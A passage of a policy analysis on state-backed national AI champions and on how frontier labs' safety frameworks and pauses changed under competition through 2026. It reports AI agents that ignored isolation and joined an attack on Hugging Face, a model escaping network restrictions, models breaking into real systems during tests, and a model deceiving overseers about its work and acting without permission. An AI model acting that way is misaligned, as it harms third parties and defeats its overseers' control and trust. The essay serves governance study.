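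Korea's programme is unusually strict about funding. A week before the law took effect, officials dropped two of the five teams, including Naver, the country's largest internet company. They objected that Naver's model used a component from the Chinese company Alibaba. Champions can lose their support every six months, so they don't have a soft budget constraint, but being judged on performance at each deadline gives them a strong reason to hurry.

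India's government backed down on AI regulation before any shareholding. In March 2024 it told companies to get its permission before releasing insufficiently tested AI models, but it withdrew the requirement two weeks later, after start-ups protested. In 2025 it chose the start-up Sarvam to build an Indian model on subsidised chips. Kalash cites reports that the government could take a small stake in return, but the terms are not public.

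An opinion article in NDTV Profit recommends such stakes for India, citing the watch and jewellery maker Titan. An agency of the state of Tamil Nadu helped to found Titan in 1984 and still owns about 27.8 per cent. The returns have been excellent, but Titan's products can't cause a catastrophe, so its history is little evidence of how a government would regulate an AI lab in which it owned shares.

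### Comparing the countries

| Country | Champion | Form of backing | Restriction at issue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral | Public investors, supercomputer time, military agreement, presidential support | EU duties for general-purpose models | In force, despite France's attempt to replace them |
| China | DeepSeek | About 4.9 per cent owned by state-backed investors; diplomatic support | Registration and content tests | Binding on backed firms; rules on catastrophic risk mostly voluntary |
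| United Kingdom | No independent lab | Support for data centres, mostly for foreign companies | Bill on the most powerful models | Promised in 2024; not introduced by September 2026 |
| South Korea | LG, SK Telecom and others | Publicly funded chips, awarded by competition | Safety duties above 10²⁶ operations | In force, but Korean models are far below the threshold |
| India | Sarvam | Subsidised chips; possible small stake | Permission before release | Withdrawn in 2024, before the backing |

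Five countries are too few to show the effects of state backing. They differ in at least five ways that could matter: whether they have a champion, how close it is to the frontier, whether the state owns shares in it, whether the government can legislate alone, and how much the country depends on American companies. Even if each were a simple yes or no, there would be 32 possible combinations, most with no country in them. Britain and France differ on nearly all five, so comparing them cannot show which difference explains why France has binding rules for powerful models and Britain does not.

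The order of events also weakens the case that backing a champion makes a government more lenient. French ministers disliked regulation before Mistral existed, and India dropped its permission rule before it chose Sarvam. In both countries, a belief that AI would bring growth could have led separately to the backing and the leniency. Governments also watch one another, so the five decisions are not independent. Britain waited for Washington, and the executives who wanted to delay the EU's rules pointed to American and Chinese competition.

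The EU may eventually offer a better comparison than any of these. Since August 2026 the same officials have supervised Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under one law, with the same duties and penalties. If the Commission excused a lapse at Mistral that it punished at an American lab of similar capability, favouritism would be the likely reason. But officials could reply that a smaller company deserves more patience, and the Act tells them to consider a company's size.

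## Whether competition has weakened the labs' safety commitments

Several frontier labs promised to restrict themselves before any government tried to. In their frontier safety frameworks, some promised to stop work if a model became dangerous before they had adequate safeguards. A company can withdraw such a promise without anyone's permission, so if competition makes labs less willing to accept restrictions, early signs should appear in their frameworks.

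Competition is a convincing explanation for a weaker safety framework only if the new version requires less of the lab than the old one, the lab gives its rivals as a reason, its conduct also becomes less careful, and other explanations fit worse. The lab might instead have learned that a test does not work, or it might want to promise less because a new law would penalize it for breaking its word.

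### OpenAI's exception for a careless rival

OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sorts models by capability instead. A model with "High" capability could, for example, help someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI may release it once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A "Critical" model would create a new kind of threat, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI is supposed to halt development of such a model until it has specified strict enough safeguards.

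This part of the revision loosened the rule less than it seems to. The old rule scored risk after taking safeguards into account, so a very capable model with good safeguards could already count as "medium".

OpenAI loosened its safety commitments mainly through a clause on what it calls marginal risk. The clause lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that lowering its safeguards doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

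If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 90 and a careless rival at 40, OpenAI could drop to 41 and still meet the requirement to be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk would probably forbid such a large cut, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. The minimum for OpenAI's safeguards therefore depends on the least careful developer in the industry, which may have no safety policy at all.

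The clause meets the first two parts of the test, since the text is weaker and OpenAI gave a rival's possible conduct as the reason. OpenAI is not known to have used the clause, which it would have to announce, but The Decoder noted reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In its framework, OpenAI attributes its greater reliance on automated tests to newer methods that improve models with less training and so allow more frequent releases. But a lab still chooses how often to release, and competition is an obvious reason to release often.

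In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to both changes. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would deal with political manipulation through its usage rules. It did not cite rivals as a reason for this change.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not build adequate safeguards before a model reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

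In the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic blames a "collective action problem". It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Yet Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise because of what its rivals might do later.

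The old promise was also less absolute than Anthropic now suggests. A footnote in the October 2024 version already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Under that version Anthropic had to stop unless a rival had behaved badly. Since February 2026 it has had to stop only in two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

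- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every serious competitor is careful.** It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

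Neither situation applies if several labs are close together and one of them is careless, which is roughly how most people describe the industry. The second condition is also hard to meet because it fails if even one competitor is careless. If Anthropic had five close competitors, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of being careful, the chance that all five were careful would be 33 per cent.

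There are possible explanations other than competition. California's law on frontier AI, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, took effect on 1 January 2026, less than eight weeks before Anthropic's revision. A promise to pause is riskier for a company when breaking it can lead to a fine. Anthropic now covers such legal duties in separate documents, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework matched to the Californian law and the EU's code. Anthropic also says it cannot specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, and that fixed lists of controls proved too rigid.

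Both explanations are plausible reasons for a vaguer policy, but unlike competition, neither explains why Anthropic would make a delay depend on how safe its competitors are. The revision therefore meets most of the test, but evidence that Anthropic has acted less cautiously is missing. In early April, six weeks after the change, it still released Mythos only to selected organisations. A company that had become careless would have sold it to everyone. It is impossible to know whether the old policy would have forced a pause since the revision.

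Two days after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic refused to give up its limits on how the Pentagon could use its models, although OpenAI was ready to take over the work. Competition evidently weakens some of a lab's commitments more than others. Anthropic lost one customer by keeping its limits on use, whereas it could lose its place among the leading labs if it halted training for a long time.

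### Google DeepMind's framework and late report

In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would put development or deployment on hold, or take additional precautions, if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. In a new version in February 2025, it said its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies, concludes that Google DeepMind has effectively voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta has also retreated from its own.

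| Lab | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Release only if the remaining risk is "medium" or lower (2023) | Release when safeguards are sufficient; may lower them if a rival is careless (2025) |
| Anthropic | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards (2024) | Delay highly capable models if clearly ahead or if all close rivals are careful (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Put work on hold or take extra precautions if safeguards are not ready (2024) | Adoption of the protocols may depend on other developers (2025) |

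Google's conduct provides some of the evidence missing in Anthropic's case. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public in March 2025 but published the first report on the model's safety tests about three weeks later. In 2023 it had promised the White House to publish such reports for all major new models. Google said the early release was experimental, but outsiders need the report most when people begin to use the model. Google never said that rivals had caused the delay, so the late report is consistent with competitive pressure but doesn't confirm it.

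Google DeepMind's later changes also broadened its framework. The Future of Life Institute credits the lab with adding manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) and models used inside the company. A framework can therefore cover more dangers while committing the lab to less, so assessing one requires checking both the risks it lists and its pause clause.

### What the compliance scores measure

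*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 companies that had signed eight commitments in 2023 and 2024. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outside experts attack its models to find weaknesses. A company got a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met.

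The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, and Apple last with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, took the top six places: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero, which implies that the other five averaged a little over 50 per cent.

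A score of zero means Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that the company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. This distinction is especially important for model weights, because a company has a good reason not to publish how it guards them. Some signatories, such as Nvidia, make their money mainly from other products, so the same promise requires different things from different companies. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments that outsiders can verify. They also want companies to say what they changed because of a commitment, since a company can get a full score for things it would have done anyway.

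This study also can't show a trend, because it scored each company only once. The AI Safety Index is better for this, since the Future of Life Institute has published four editions. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, but it leaves the grading to outside experts. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts, including the race modeller Robert Trager, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The institute averaged their grades in six areas on a scale where C is 2.0 and A is 4.0.

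| Company | Score | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

Four companies' grades fell, one rose and three stayed the same, which looks like a mild decline. OpenAI's fall is doubtful, however, because its score is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+ and the institute still gives it a C+ elsewhere in the same report. The summer edition also added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, which may have lowered grades without any change in a company's conduct. Reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute cannot verify what companies say about themselves.

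Mistral said the method was unsuited to its open models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, so some of the difference between the top and bottom labs reflects their willingness to answer questions.

The reviewers' comments are more informative about competition than their grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that they accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" on pauses. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added their clauses about rivals roughly a year before Anthropic's February revision, so Anthropic can't have started the trend.

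### The pauses of 2026

The labs began to stop more work than ever before while the frameworks were at their weakest. The first cause was the break-in at Hugging Face on 11–13 July. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had been working on a cybersecurity test and were supposed to be isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

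OpenAI then stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It later let individual projects resume under tighter controls. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

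Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed a wider pause on 18 August. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said work would stay paused for "as long as it takes" teams to meet the new requirements.

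Whether OpenAI kept its own rule is debatable. The 2025 framework calls for halting development at the Critical level until the company has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August, 11 days after the warning about Astra. Some training of Astra continued in environments that met the new standards. OpenAI could fairly answer that its finding was only preliminary and that those standards were the required safeguards. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later, limiting the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

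On 20 September a model in training escaped its network restrictions through a misconfigured DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家.

A week later OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She also gave as a reason that it pushed ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The blogger thezvi quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

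Anthropic and Meta also reported pausing or delaying some work. Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during badly configured tests. In a post of 31 August, it said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Indian news site ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

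| Work stopped | What came before | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training of models for release, August | Hugging Face break-in and the warning about Astra | Two weeks |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments, August | Break-ins by its own models | Several weeks |
| Meta's Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Not published |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September | Escape through the DNS | 11 days |
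| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Cancelled |

### Why they stopped and what it cost

No law required any of these pauses. But a company whose software breaks into someone else's computers can expect lawsuits and official inquiries, and a senator opened one into OpenAI in September. Hugging Face made the attack public before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, so OpenAI couldn't have kept the incident secret. It also had to consider public opinion, and a September poll cited by Associated Press found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

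The pause over Astra and the cancelled release are better evidence of self-restraint, because OpenAI acted on internal test results that no outsider had seen. But OpenAI may have cancelled the release mainly for commercial reasons. Business users would be unlikely to want a model that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions, and Altman said on television that the decision was in the "normal course" because the model would not have been good for users. Whatever the motive, the cancellation kept a less trustworthy model off the market.

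The two OpenAI training pauses lasted 25 days in total, which is at most about a fifth of a four-month lead or 9 per cent of a nine-month one. If a successful launch is worth roughly $1 billion a month, a 25-day delay would cost at most about $800 million. OpenAI describes the costs and delays as "significant" but has given no figure.

Permanent precautions may be a greater burden than the pauses. OpenAI now uses automated classifiers to monitor its models' activity and alert staff to suspected attacks or theft. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the activity it covers. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The Hugging Face attack went on for days, so even a response that slow would have made a large difference. OpenAI admits in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that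 its new requirements slow the release of models.

OpenAI's competitors did not wait for it. PYMNTS covered the August pause under the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September incident. In many race models, a lab that has fallen behind cuts corners to catch up. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra just after Anthropic had moved ahead, which is some evidence against that prediction. thezvi suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by holding back its next top model until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up.

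These pauses were also much shorter than those described in the old frameworks. A lab that stopped until it could show that a dangerous model was safe might have to wait for years. The labs have accepted weeks of delay while rivals continued, but they have withdrawn or qualified the promises that could have set them back much further. This is what one would expect if competition limits how much a company will sacrifice for safety without eliminating its concern for it.

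### Promises that survive a careless rival

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed solving this problem in three steps: outside evaluators working inside each lab, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, regardless of what other companies did. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

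Altman did more than promise to match Anthropic. According to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*, he wrote that "pacing" did not mean stopping, that it would be well worth its cost, and that companies shouldn't wait for legislation before adding safeguards. He also said that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", a structured argument that a model will be safe, before some of its large training runs. Most earlier frameworks focused on release, which is too late if a model can break out during training. Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and he could cite the Muse delay as proof that a company can slow down alone.

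Amodei's first step doesn't depend on rivals because it takes little time. Anthropic's policy is divided in much the same way. Its promises to delay development depend on what competitors do. Whatever they do, the company promises to maintain its current protections against helping people make known chemical and biological weapons, to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and to pay for a roughly annual outside check that it follows its own procedures.

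In the months before the summer pauses, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive all endorsed slowing or pausing frontier development. The Future of Life Institute points out that these statements applied only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that each could verify. No company offered to go first, and none defined what would trigger a pause or who would end it. On these terms, a lab can sincerely support a pause while being almost certain that it will never have to make one. Semafor reported in February that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind thought no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

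A conditional promise can still be useful if somebody checks the condition. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. The body could give Anthropic the evidence it needs that some competitors are careful, which would make its promise to match them easier to enforce. But Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs are not among the planned founders, and a single careless lab among them would release Anthropic from the promise.

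Anthropic and OpenAI also set conditions on using rivals as a justification. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards for this reason, it must say so publicly. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its rivals are just as dangerous, its risk report must compare its precautions with theirs, and its board and the trust that helps govern the company must approve the report. But the companies can rewrite these rules, and Anthropic revised its policy four more times between April and July 2026.

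### Labs closer to a government

The Future of Life Institute examined whether four American labs had weakened a promise to pause, and all four had. Differences in how close the labs are to the government therefore can't explain which of them did so. OpenAI added its clause about rivals three months after announcing Stargate at the White House, and Anthropic changed its policy in the same week that the administration cut it off.

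Closeness to the state probably mattered more for military work. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all moved away from earlier bans on military use, which could gain them the government as a customer. Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, the same day it revised its frontier framework. It cited global competition for AI leadership and said that democracies should lead, which is also the national argument for backing a champion. But Pentagon contracts could have attracted the labs even if the government had never treated them as champions.

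The two lowest places in the Index went to Mistral and DeepSeek, both of which now have state investors. Two particular companies would take the bottom two of nine places by chance only once in 36 times, but those odds overstate the evidence that state investment lowered their grades. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and DeepSeek's first outside funding round was that month, so its grade almost entirely reflects conduct before the state bought any shares. Mistral has had a state investor since it was two months old, which leaves no earlier period for comparison. Other differences might also explain the low grades, since both companies are much smaller than the American leaders, publish their models' weights and did not answer the survey.

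If three labs were close to a government and three were not, and only the close ones weakened their safety commitments, that split would still happen by chance one time in 20. Real labs are harder to sort into such groups. Anthropic went from a government blacklist to a reported list of national champions within nine months, and its safety policy changed five times in about half that period.

It may soon be possible to compare DeepSeek before and after state investment. In early December the Future of Life Institute still listed the summer edition of the Index among its recent projects, so the next edition should be the first to grade DeepSeek with the state among its owners. A change in the grade might have little to do with the state, however, because most of the new money came from private investors and any large sum could change the company's safety work.
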